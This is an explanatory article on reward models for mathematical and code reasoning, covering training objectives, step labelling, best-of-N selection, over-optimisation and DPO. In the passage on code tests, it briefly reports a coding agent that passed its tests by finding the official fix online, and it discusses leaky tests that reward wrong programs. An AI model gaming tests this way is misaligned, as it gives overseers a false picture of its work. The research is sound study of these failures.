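# Reward models for mathematical and code reasoning: training objectives, generalisation and over-optimisation

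## What a reward model for reasoning does

A reward model for reasoning is a neural network that takes a mathematical or programming problem and a proposed solution, and scores how likely the solution is to be correct. The solutions come from a language model called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Developers usually build the reward model from a language model too, by adding a small output layer that produces a number and training the whole network on solutions that people or programs have marked right or wrong. They use the scores to pick the best of several solutions or to train the policy to write better ones.

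*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its labelling of solutions with a short algebra problem. The task is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. The table shows two solutions, with made-up scores of the kind a reward model might give to each step.

| Step | Solution A | Score | Solution B | Score |
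|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Numerator x, denominator 3x − 7 | 0.99 | Numerator x, denominator 3x − 7 | 0.99 |
| 2 | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 0.98 | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 5x = 2(3x − 7) | 0.98 | 5x = 2(3x − 7) | 0.98 |
| 4 | 5x = 6x − 14 | 0.97 | 5x = 6x − 7 | 0.05 |
| 5 | x = 14 | 0.98 | x = 7 | 0.10 |

Solution B goes wrong at step 4, which multiplies the 3x by 2 but not the 7. An outcome reward model, which learns from one label per solution (usually whether the final answer is right), might give A a score of 0.94 and B a score of 0.08. The low score doesn't identify the step with the error. A process reward model learns from labels on individual steps and scores each step, as shown in the table. Comparing whole solutions then requires combining the step scores. Lightman and colleagues multiply them and treat the product as the probability that every step is correct, which here is 0.90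 for A and 0.005 for B.

The word "outcome" refers to the training label, not to where the scores appear. Many outcome reward models produce a probability after every token (a word or piece of a word), and Lightman and colleagues use only the last one. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, distinguishes both kinds from the reward models common in training chat assistants. Those learn from pairs of answers through the Bradley-Terry loss, which depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores.

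Reward models trained on final answers came before those trained on individual steps. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and trained a "verifier" on 100 sampled solutions to each training problem, each labelled by whether its final answer was correct. On test problems, the verifier scored another 100 sampled solutions and the highest-scoring one was kept. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once, a gain the paper equates to a roughly 30-fold increase in model size. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) used the same problems to compare labels on final answers with labels on steps. Its best system reduced the share of correct answers that relied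 on a faulty step from 14.0%, in the best earlier work, to 3.4%.

### Choosing among sampled solutions

Cobbe and colleagues' procedure, now called best-of-N, samples N solutions, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose the policy writes five solutions to the fraction problem. Three end in 7, with scores of 0.08, 0.06 and 0.05, and two end in 14, with scores of 0.94 and 0.88. Best-of-5 returns a solution ending in 14. Majority voting, which uses no reward model and returns the most common final answer, gives 7. Uesato and colleagues combine the two methods by adding up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer. Here the total is 1.82 for 14 and 0.19 for 7, so the combined method returns 14.

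Voting adds little compute and is very hard to improve on for problems that the policy mostly gets right. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) looks at GSM8K problems on which 32 samples included both right and wrong answers. When most of the answers were right, voting chose correctly 99.7% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the paper's own learned scorer. When right answers were in the minority, voting was correct 19.3% of the time, slightly worse than picking a sample at random (21.7%). A learned score has the most room to help on those harder problems.

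No selection method can do better than pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of the N samples is correct, and methods can fall far short of it. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) drew 100 solutions per problem from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on 500 competition-style mathematics problems. At least one solution was right for 98.6% of the problems. The first sample alone scored 78.0% and majority voting scored 83.0%. Selection by the top model on RewardBench, a public ranking of reward models, scored 78.2%, almost no better than the first sample.

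*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) argues for reporting coverage (pass@N) separately from selection accuracy, and the Llama figures show why. When the pool contained a correct solution, the reward model selected one about 79% of the time and voting about 84%. On graduate-level science questions, however, the same reward model beat voting, 49.7% to 47.4%. The scores do carry information, since a weighted combination of 33 reward models and prompted language models reached 93.4% on the mathematics problems. Lightman and colleagues got better results from a single process reward model, trained on human step labels for the same kind of problem they tested it on. It beat voting at every number of samples they tried, and the gap widened with more samples.

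Step scores can also be used to choose between solutions before they are finished. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes search methods that score partial solutions and drop the weak ones, which saves the computation needed to complete them.

### Training the policy on the scores

The other use changes the policy itself. The policy writes solutions, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring solutions more probable. The standard objective is expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

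$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here x is a problem from the training set D, y is a solution that the policy π writes, and r(x, y) is its score. π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from π_ref. To compute it, take the logarithm of the ratio of a solution's probability under π to its probability under π_ref, and average this over solutions written by π. The number β sets how strongly drift is penalised. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy near text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

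The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Z(x) is the sum, over all possible solutions, of the product of the other two factors, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any one problem, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π\*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is at most zero, and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* maximises the objective.

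The optimal policy multiplies each solution's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose the starting model writes solution A 20% of the time and solution B 80% of the time, and A scores 1 and B scores 0. The optimal policy then writes A about 40% of the time with β = 1, 65% with β = 0.5, and more than 99.9% with β = 0.1. Adding a constant to every score for the same problem doesn't change the policy, because the change in Z(x) cancels it. A solution with zero probability under the starting model keeps zero probability, however high its score.

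Errors in the reward model's score enter the same exponent. With β = 0.1, scoring a wrong solution 0.3 too high makes it about 20 times more likely, relative to other solutions, than an accurate score would. Such errors can lead to over-optimisation, where higher scores no longer bring more correct solutions. Over-optimisation also occurs in best-of-N sampling, where Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy start to fall once they ranked more than 400 samples.

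Nobody can sum over all possible solutions, so training approaches the optimum in small steps. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes group relative policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm in which the policy generates a group of solutions to each problem. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one solution in four gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, theormalised values are +1.73 for the first and −0.58 for each of the others, so training makes the first more likely and the others less likely.

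Outcome and process reward models differ in when they give a reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) formalises an outcome reward as zero at every token except the last, so it does not indicate which step was responsible for it. A process reward is given at the end of each step.

### Why learned scores remain in use

The objective works with any source of reward, and a learned model is often not the best one. A verifiable reward comes from a fixed check, in which a program compares the final answer with a known one or runs the code against unit tests. Yang and colleagues credit such rewards with substantial gains in mathematics and code, but several gaps remain.

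The simplest reason to use a reward model is that new problems, unlike training problems, don't come with answer keys. A system that has sampled 100 solutions to a user's question has no known answer to check them against, so it must pick the most common answer or use a learned score.

A solution can also reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, and a check of the final answer alone gives it full marks. Uesato and colleagues describe a problem in which a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice on each outing. Asked how many masks he uses in two days, their model multiplied 3 by 2, wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", and doubled the 6 to get the correct answer, 12.

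How often a right answer rests on faulty reasoning depends heavily on the problems. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) had people check 117 right answers to hard competition problems, and they found sound reasoning behind 49.6% of them. None of the 13 answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had sound reasoning. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) used Anthropic's model Claude as the judge and found flaws in 26% of the solutions with right answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested leading models of that year on 32 questions that a weaker model had only ever got right by faulty reasoning. GPT-5-thinking's reasoning was faulty in 4 of its 29 right answers and o4-mini's in 12 of 25. That choice of questions inflates the rates, but the results show that stronger models still reached some right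 answers by faulty reasoning.

Uesato and colleagues found some evidence that a learned reward reduces reasoning errors. When they trained a policy directly on final answers, 12.4% of its correct answers contained a faulty step, compared with 5.5% when they trained it on the scores of an outcome reward model. The reward model had itself learned only from final answers, but its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with final-answer labels 77% of the time, which suggests that it had learned to recognise faulty steps. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the 12.4% could be anything from 2.1% to 22.8% depending on how strictly one counts disagreements between raters. They also warn that the agreement with step labels may be specific to mathematics, where faulty steps seldom lead to correct answers.

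The tests used to check code are often faulty. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public sets of programming tasks for reinforcement learning, in which the tests for 25 to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. These errors do not average out over training, because the same wrong program is rewarded every time. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) also describes tests that fail correct code, and a coding agent that passes by finding the official fix on the internet. A learned model that reads the code might flag some of these programs, but it will also make mistakes.

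Other tasks have no fixed check. Even for final answers, *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) finds that replacing a rule-based matcher with a strong language model matters much more when the answers are hard to verify. A proof in ordinary prose may have no final answer at all, and *ProofVerifier* (2026) points out that its reward has to cover the whole argument. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a language model to grade proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, starting from marks by mathematicians, and used it as the reward model for a second model that writes proofs. With extensive search at test time, the resulting system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a hard undergraduate competition, as marked by human experts. Formal mathematics is the exception. When a policy writes its proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step, the checker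 gives an exact reward. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how the AlphaProof system learned this way. Outside mathematics and code, Yang and colleagues list creative writing, open-ended questions and complex agent tasks among the tasks that have no deterministic check.

So the case for a learned reward model depends on how far its scores can be trusted, which raises three questions. Which training objective gives the most accurate scores? Can a model trained on step-by-step solutions to one set of problems still tell right from wrong on different kinds of problems? And do the scores still track correctness when a policy, or a search over many samples, is used to maximise them?

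## Labelling solutions and steps

Training data for a reward model consists of problems, solutions and labels. Most automatic labelling compares a solution's final answer with a known one, so it needs problems that come with answers. Lightman and colleagues built PRM800K, a set of human step labels, from 12,000 of the 12,500 competition problems in the MATH dataset and kept the other 500 for testing. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which labels steps automatically, used GSM8K and MATH. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, gathered about 500,000 problems with known answers.

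The choice of language model that writes the solutions also matters. A single model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote all the solutions in PRM800K, while *Math-Shepherd* sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of two much smaller open models. *Math-Shepherd* also used both datasets to train reward models for LLaMA models' solutions to MATH problems, and those trained on its automatic labels did better than those trained on PRM800K's human labels. The paper attributes this to its dataset being four times larger and to GPT-4's solutions differing from LLaMA's. Datasets for training on pairs also need several attempts at each problem. Preference trees organise these by pairing correct and incorrect attempts at each turn.

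Labelling solutions at random wastes effort on obvious mistakes. Lightman and colleagues mostly showed their labellers solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model, which they retrained over ten rounds. In this main phase, 13.2% of the solutions reached the correct answer, but 74.1% of the labelled steps were correct, because a wrong solution often starts well. *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025) reports that a model trained on 40,000 examples chosen for their uncertainty found errors better than models trained on 200,000 to 500,000 automatically labelled examples from other datasets.

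### Cutting a solution into steps

Most mathematics datasets split solutions into steps at line breaks. Lightman and colleagues first trained their solution-writing model to put each step on its own line. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that other models use line breaks less predictably when they built *ProcessBench*, a test set of 3,400 mathematics solutions. Experts marked the first wrong step in these solutions. Some solutions were split into many fragments too short to judge, while others packed several inferences into one paragraph. The team removed all the line breaks and had a language model insert new ones. The model altered the text of fewer than 0.5% of the solutions, and the team dropped any whose final answer had changed.

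### Human step labels

PRM800K contains about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions, filtered from 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, so that they would not favour one method. They marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution, and all remaining steps are negative. A correct step can therefore be labelled negative if it is too hard to verify. *VersaPRM* (2025) uses a similar rule to label steps in many subjects.

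In the main phase, labellers stopped at the first negative step. In solution B to the fraction problem above, they would mark the first three steps positive and 5x = 6x − 7 negative, and leave x = 7 unlabelled. That last step follows correctly from a false equation, so people could reasonably disagree about how to label it. Stopping at the first mistake also saves labour and simplifies comparison with outcome labels, because the step labels add only the location of that mistake. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule under which any step derived from an earlier mistake is wrong, including x = 7. Anyone pooling datasets has to reconcile such rules first.

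Expert labelling takes a lot of time on hard problems. The *Hard2Verify* labels cover 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, mostly olympiad-style proofs, and took more than 500 hours of work, including three rounds of review, or about 16 minutes per step. At the same rate, labelling a set the size of PRM800K would take more than 200,000 hours.

Human labellers also disagree. Lightman and colleagues accepted labellers who matched the researchers' own labels on at least 75% of 30 screening questions. For *ProcessBench*, three experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked each solution, and up to two more joined until three agreed. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions, nearly all because no three experts agreed. Among the faulty solutions that remained, the first three experts all agreed on 66.7% for grade-school problems but only 47.8% for problems from Omni-MATH, the hardest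 source. Even expert labels made with reference solutions are therefore least certain on the hardest problems, where a learned score would be most useful.

### Rollout labels

*Math-Shepherd* replaces the human labeller with sampling. To label step i of a solution whose correct final answer is a\*, the procedure is:

1. Keep the problem and the solution up to and including step i, and discard the rest.
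2. Have a language model, called the completer, write N independent continuations (rollouts), each ending in a final answer a_j.
3. Compare each a_j with a\*.
4. Turn the number of matches into a label, then repeat for the next step.

The label can be hard or soft:

$$y_i^{\text{hard}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_j=a^* \text{ for at least one } j\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad y_i^{\text{soft}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_j=a^*]$$

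Suppose the completer continues solution A from its third step, 5x = 2(3x − 7), and 6 of 8 continuations reach 14. The soft label is 0.75 and the hard label is 1. The step is correct, and the two failures come from errors the completer made after it.

Now suppose it continues solution B from the faulty fourth step, 5x = 6x − 7. Six continuations end with the answer 7, but in the other two it rechecks the line, restores the missing 14 and finishes correctly. The soft label is 0.25, but the hard label is still 1, so the training data label a wrong step as correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) identifies this kind of self-correction as a source of inflated labels. Models that check their own work more often will inflate the labels further.

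More rollouts do not fix hard labels. If a continuation from some step succeeds with probability p, the chance that the step gets a hard label of 1 is

$$P(y^{\text{hard}}=1)=1-(1-p)^N$$

If each rollout from a wrong step succeeds with probability p = 0.1, the chance that at least one succeeds is 34% with 4 rollouts, 57% with 8 and almost 100% with 64. Soft labels become more precise with more rollouts, but with 8 rollouts and a true success rate of 0.75 the standard error is still about 0.15. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the same binomial model to show that "correct" labels based on few successful rollouts are the least reliable.

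*Math-Shepherd* checked its method against its own hand labels for 160 steps. Hard labels were 86% accurate with 4 rollouts and less accurate with more, which the paper attributes to false positives. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels as rollouts increased, but reward models trained on the two kinds performed about equally well. The 86% comes from grade-school problems that had been in the completer's training data. Removing them from that data made the labels markedly worse, so the figure is weak evidence about labels on unfamiliar problems.

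Other rules use the same rollouts differently. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) judges a step by comparing its success rate with that of the steps before it. A fall from 6 in 8 to 2 in 8 would then count against solution B's fourth step, though it does not change the hard label. The researchers checked 450 of the resulting labels by hand and corrected 46.

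Rollouts need no experts but take a lot of computation. Labelling every step of a 16-step solution with 8 rollouts each takes 128 continuations. Binary search finds the first wrong step with fewer. It tests a middle step, then moves later if any continuation succeeds and earlier if none does. This takes about 4 rounds, or 32 continuations. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) shortens the search further by starting where errors usually occur in problems of that difficulty. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) builds a similar idea into a tree search. Reward models trained on its labels did better than those trained on PRM800K or the *Math-Shepherd* data when their scores were used to weight votes among 64 solutions. The gain over plain voting was modest, from 67.2%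 to 69.4% on MATH problems with Google's Gemini Pro.

### Correctness and the chance of success

A rollout label estimates how likely the completer is to reach the right answer from a given point, not whether the last step is correct. Zhang and colleagues argue that training on rollout labels turns a process reward model into something close to a value model, the reinforcement learning term for a model that predicts future success.

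On hard problems, a correct opening step may get a label of 0 because the completer cannot finish the problem. A wrong step may get a label of 1 because a continuation reaches the correct answer through faulty reasoning, which the answer check does not detect. In *ProcessBench*, experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of the solutions with correct final answers to grade-school problems, and in 51.8% of the solutions with correct final answers to Omni-MATH problems.

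Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters by labelling the same 860,000 solutions in two ways. They took one set of labels from 8 rollouts per step and the other from a model judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which they prompted to check each paragraph in order and stop at the first error. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on each set, and others on PRM800K and on the original *Math-Shepherd* data. The *ProcessBench* score in the table is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of how often the model locates the first error in a faulty solution and how often it accepts a correct one. The best-of-8 column gives the average accuracy over seven sets of test problems.

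| Labels | Training samples | *ProcessBench* F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (*Math-Shepherd* data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts (new data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge (same solutions) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The model trained on human labels was the best at finding errors and used the fewest training samples. The comparison between rollout labels and judge labels is better controlled, because only the labels differ. PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset, also has different problems and solutions, and its labels follow much the same first-error rule as *ProcessBench*.

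The effect depends strongly on difficulty. On grade-school problems, rollout labels gave the best F1 of the three main methods, at 74.0, compared with 68.2 for human labels and 60.9 for judge labels. On Omni-MATH they gave the worst, at 19.8, compared with 44.3 for human labels and 36.1 for judge labels. The rollout-trained model accepted only 54.4% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions, while the judge-trained model accepted 95.4%. A model that had learned to predict failure on hard problems, whether or not the steps were right, would be expected to reject correct solutions in this way.

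The three main methods rank in the opposite order on best-of-8, but the gaps are small and majority voting beat all three with 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues point out that best-of-N counts a right answer as correct even when the reasoning is faulty, so a reward model that correctly rejects such solutions can lose accuracy.

Their remedy is a consensus filter, which keeps a solution only when the rollouts and the judge agree on where the first error is. The filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. Training on this subset gave a much better *ProcessBench* score than training on all the rollout labels, and about the same score as training on all the judge's labels.

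Hard and soft labels performed about equally on 3 million unfiltered solutions, but hard labels were clearly better on the 1.5 million that passed the filter. Zhang and colleagues suggest that soft labels blur the distinction between correct and incorrect steps by giving many correct steps values below 1. Results also got worse as they required more successful rollouts to label a step correct. The most lenient rule, one success in eight, worked best even though it accepts errors like the one in solution B. A likely reason is that stricter thresholds mislabel many correct steps on hard problems, which hurts results more than catching extra errors helps.

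Using hard labels and the filter, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 73.5 on *ProcessBench*, compared with 56.5 for the PRM800K-trained model and 61.2 for the much larger judge that had helped to label its data. It also beat majority voting in best-of-8, with 67.6%. Agreement between two imperfect methods can therefore produce better training data than either method alone. However, it cannot remove mistakes that both methods make, and it probably discards many of the hardest solutions.

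### Labels for code

Unit tests can be used to label code, just as a known answer can be used to label a mathematical solution. A program gets the label 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. For repairs to an existing codebase, *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) requires the new code to pass the tests that the bug caused to fail, without breaking any that already passed.

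The faulty tests described earlier also produce wrong labels. Suppose a program should return the median of a list but instead sorts the list and returns one element from the middle. If every test uses a list of odd length, the program passes and is labelled "correct". Tests can also be too strict. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* traces wrongly rejected repairs to individual checks, such as one that requires the exact wording of a message when the task description never gave that wording.

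*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) added problems with weak or faulty tests to a policy's training and found that either kind could make the policy settle early on poor strategies or make training collapse. But stronger tests do not guarantee a better policy. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* trained a small coding model on the same problems with either the original tests or a much larger set. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points with no matching gain on new problems. The larger set removed the inflation but did little to improve the model.

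Language models can also write the tests. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), tests written by a 4-billion-parameter model improved a larger policy about as much as ground-truth tests did.

Labelling steps in code requires deciding what counts as a step. Treating each line as a step can produce hundreds of steps per program, and a single line often means little without its neighbours. Some systems score a plan written in ordinary language before the code, but a good plan can still lead to a faulty program. *DreamPRM-Code* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) groups related blocks of code into functions and treats each function as a step. It prompts the policy to write the main function first, then the helper functions, each with a short description of its purpose. For a shortest-path problem, step 1 is a main function that selects Dijkstra's algorithm,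 step 2 carries it out and step 3 builds the graph.

Rollouts supply the labels for unfinished programs: a model completes the program several times, and the tests check each version. *DreamPRM-Code* then corrects these noisy labels using the test results for finished programs, which it treats as reliable:

$$\theta^*(Y)=\arg\min_{\theta}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(X),\,Y\big),\qquad\quad \min_{Y}\;\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta^*(Y)}(X_{\text{final}}),\,Y_{\text{final}}\big)$$

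Here X are the unfinished programs and Y their rollout labels, while X_final are the finished programs and Y_final their test results. The reward model is f_θ, with parameters θ, and L is the prediction error. The left-hand problem trains the reward model on the current labels. The right-hand problem adjusts those labels so that the trained model predicts the test results better. For example, the method raises a main function's label from 0.25 to 0.4 if that would improve the predictions for finished programs. Weak tests would push the corrections in the wrong direction.

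The researchers tested the method on 131 recent competition problems, with OpenAI's o4-mini writing four programs for each. Without selection, the policy solved 77.1%. An outcome reward model raised this to 79.4%, function-level scores to 80.2%, and function-level scores with corrected labels to 80.9%. With so few problems, correcting the labels added only one solved problem, and the full method solved only two more than the outcome model. *FunPRM* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence by testing a refined version of the method on 454 problems with four weaker policies. The refined version beat the outcome model by 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points. The paper also shows that some programs for hard problems consist of a single function, which leaves only one step to score.

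### Comparing the labelling methods

| Method | Cost | Typical errors | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human step labels | Highest, especially when experts are needed | Disagreement, which grows with difficulty | Any subject with qualified labellers |
| Rollouts | Several continuations per step | Wrong steps that the completer repairs; correct steps that it cannot finish | Problems with a known answer or tests |
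| Model judge | One reading of each solution | Errors that the judge misses | Any subject that the judge knows well |
| Rollouts and judge in agreement | Both of the above, with over half the data discarded in one large trial | Mistakes that both make | Problems with a known answer or tests |
| Final answers or unit tests | Lowest once the answers or tests exist | Faulty reasoning behind right answers; weak or overly strict tests | Mathematics with known answers; code |

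Model judges can be used on a wider range of tasks than other automatic methods, but their reliability outside mathematics varies with the kind of step. *PRO-Step* (2026) used one to label the work of a system that searches for documents and answers questions from them. People who checked 50 examples agreed with 84% of the judge's labels. A frontier model audited the labels separately, and its agreement with the judge, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for the reasoning in between. Formal proof tools offer stricter checks. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses one to flag any unjustified step, whereas *ProcessBench* counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity.

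Developers can also reserve human labelling for cases where the automatic signals are uncertain. In their survey, Zheng and colleagues describe a system that does this, ActPRM.

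## Training on pairs, with and without an absolute-reward term

Once the solutions have labels, developers choose a loss, the quantity that training reduces. Some losses train the model to classify each solution separately as right or wrong. Others use two solutions to the same problem and penalise the model unless it scores the better one well above the other. Comparison became standard for chat assistants, where a question often has many acceptable answers, and developers carried it over to mathematics and code.

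### The Bradley-Terry loss

The pairwise loss comes from a 1952 model by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, in which each competitor's chance of winning a contest is proportional to its strength. Here the competitors are a correct solution y_c and an incorrect solution y_r to the same problem x. Each one's strength is the exponential of its score, written r_c and r_r for short:

$$P(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)=\frac{e^{r_c}}{e^{r_c}+e^{r_r}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_c-r_r)}}=\sigma(r_c-r_r)$$

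Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by the exponential of r_c gives the second. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training makes this probability as high as possible for the pairs in the data, which is the same as minimising its negative logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}_{BT}=-\log\sigma(r_c-r_r)$$

If the correct solution scores 1 and the incorrect one scores −1, the difference of 2 gives the correct solution a 0.88 probability of winning, and the loss is 0.127. The loss is 0.693 if the scores are equal and 2.127 if they are swapped.

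Adding a constant k to both scores does not change the loss, because (r_c + k) − (r_r + k) = r_c − r_r. The constant can differ from problem to problem. Rafailov and colleagues describe this as a well-known under-specification, because reward functions that differ only by a problem-dependent term predict the same preferences. In practice the constants are not arbitrary, since a network shares its parameters across problems, but the loss does not control them.

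Adding a constant to every score for a problem doesn't affect best-of-N, which compares only solutions to the same problem, but it does affect other uses. In the earlier example of score-weighted voting, 14 beat 7 by 1.82 to 0.19. Two solutions end in 14 and three end in 7, so adding 2 to every score changes the totals to 5.82 and 6.19, and the wrong answer wins. A constant also rules out using a fixed threshold to reject a problem on which every sampled solution is wrong.

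Direct preference optimisation (DPO) applies the same loss to the policy itself, without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula for the optimal policy to express the reward through the policy, as β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The second term is the same for both solutions, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss and leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

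Each log-ratio, multiplied by β, is an implicit reward for a whole solution, though later methods also derive step rewards from it. The reward is positive if training has made the solution more likely than it was under the starting model, and negative if less likely. Suppose β = 0.1 and the implicit rewards are −1 for the correct solution and −3 for the incorrect one. Training has then made the correct solution about 22,000 times less likely and the incorrect one about 10 trillion times less likely. The loss is 0.127, the same as if the correct solution had become 22,000 times more likely and the incorrect one 22,000 times less likely.

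### How UltraInteract pairs attempts

In *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024) tested these methods on reasoning. They built the UltraInteract dataset from 12 existing sets of mathematics, code and logic problems, choosing problems that GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to solve. It has about 86,000 problems and 220,000 pairs of correct and incorrect attempts. About 52% of the pairs are mathematics, 44% code and 4% logic.

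Each problem that allows several turns has a preference tree, which grows as follows:

1. A language model breaks the problem into parts and writes an attempt in text or Python, marking each step.
2. A Python interpreter runs any code, and a check against the known answer or tests shows whether the attempt is right.
3. The team pairs one correct attempt with one incorrect attempt.
4. The correct attempt ends its branch. GPT-4, with the reference answer in front of it, points out the errors in the incorrect attempt.
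5. The models try again from the incorrect attempt and its feedback, which yields another pair. The tree stops after at most five turns.

For the fraction problem, the first pair would be solutions A and B, and the feedback would point to the error in B's fourth step. A second pair might compare a repair that reaches 14 with one that contains the equation 5x = 6x + 14 and reaches −14. Of the roughly 73,000 problems with a tree, 53% ended after one turn and 21% continued to the fifth.

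Each pair in UltraInteract compares two whole attempts, with no labels for individual steps. Solutions A and B have the same first three steps, but B is labelled only as the worse solution, with no indication that its fourth step is the faulty one. A reward model trained on UltraInteract is therefore an outcome reward model, even though the solutions are divided into steps.

For diversity, the team also took the two attempts in a pair from different language models. They generated correct attempts with GPT-3.5 Turbo first, then GPT-4 Turbo, and for the hardest problems they gave a model the reference solution as a guide. The incorrect attempts came from four open-weight models. A reward model could therefore reduce its loss partly by learning to recognise the style of OpenAI's models. The team removed code with syntax errors so that the reward model could not rely on them to spot incorrect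 attempts, but this does not remove differences in style.

### DPO and the rewards of correct solutions

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, on correct solutions. They then trained it further with three algorithms, DPO, KTO and NCA (noise contrastive alignment), using the UltraInteract pairs and 340,000 pairs from the chat dataset UltraFeedback. KTO labels each answer as desirable or undesirable instead of comparing two. NCA also sets a target for each answer separately.

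| Training | Average of 12 tests | MATH | LeetCode | Multi-turn mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 46.5 | 32.6 | 20.0 | 28.4 |
| + DPO | 44.5 | 28.3 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
| + KTO | 48.8 | 33.2 | 18.9 | 43.6 |
| + NCA | 48.1 | 34.2 | 14.4 | 38.7 |

DPO lowered 8 of the 12 scores, most of all on LeetCode's competition-level programming problems, where the other two algorithms also lowered the score. It helped with multi-turn problems, but some of that gain probably comes from the data, because the fine-tuned model had seen only single-turn solutions from UltraInteract. With a 70-billion-parameter model, DPO training failed as the rewards fell towards minus infinity.

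The implicit rewards of incorrect solutions fell under all three algorithms. Those of correct solutions rose under KTO and NCA but dropped below zero under DPO. The paper attributes this drop to DPO's loss, which does not depend on the absolute level of the rewards. Lowering the probability of a preferred answer matters little in chat, where many other answers are acceptable, but more in reasoning, where correct answers are rare. As support, the paper notes that the final rewards of correct solutions were highest under KTO, then NCA, then DPO, the same order as average performance.

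The correlation covers three algorithms, and two random rankings of three items agree one time in six. The algorithms also differ in other ways. The top two switched places in the 70-billion-parameter model, where NCA averaged 59.0 and KTO 58.4.

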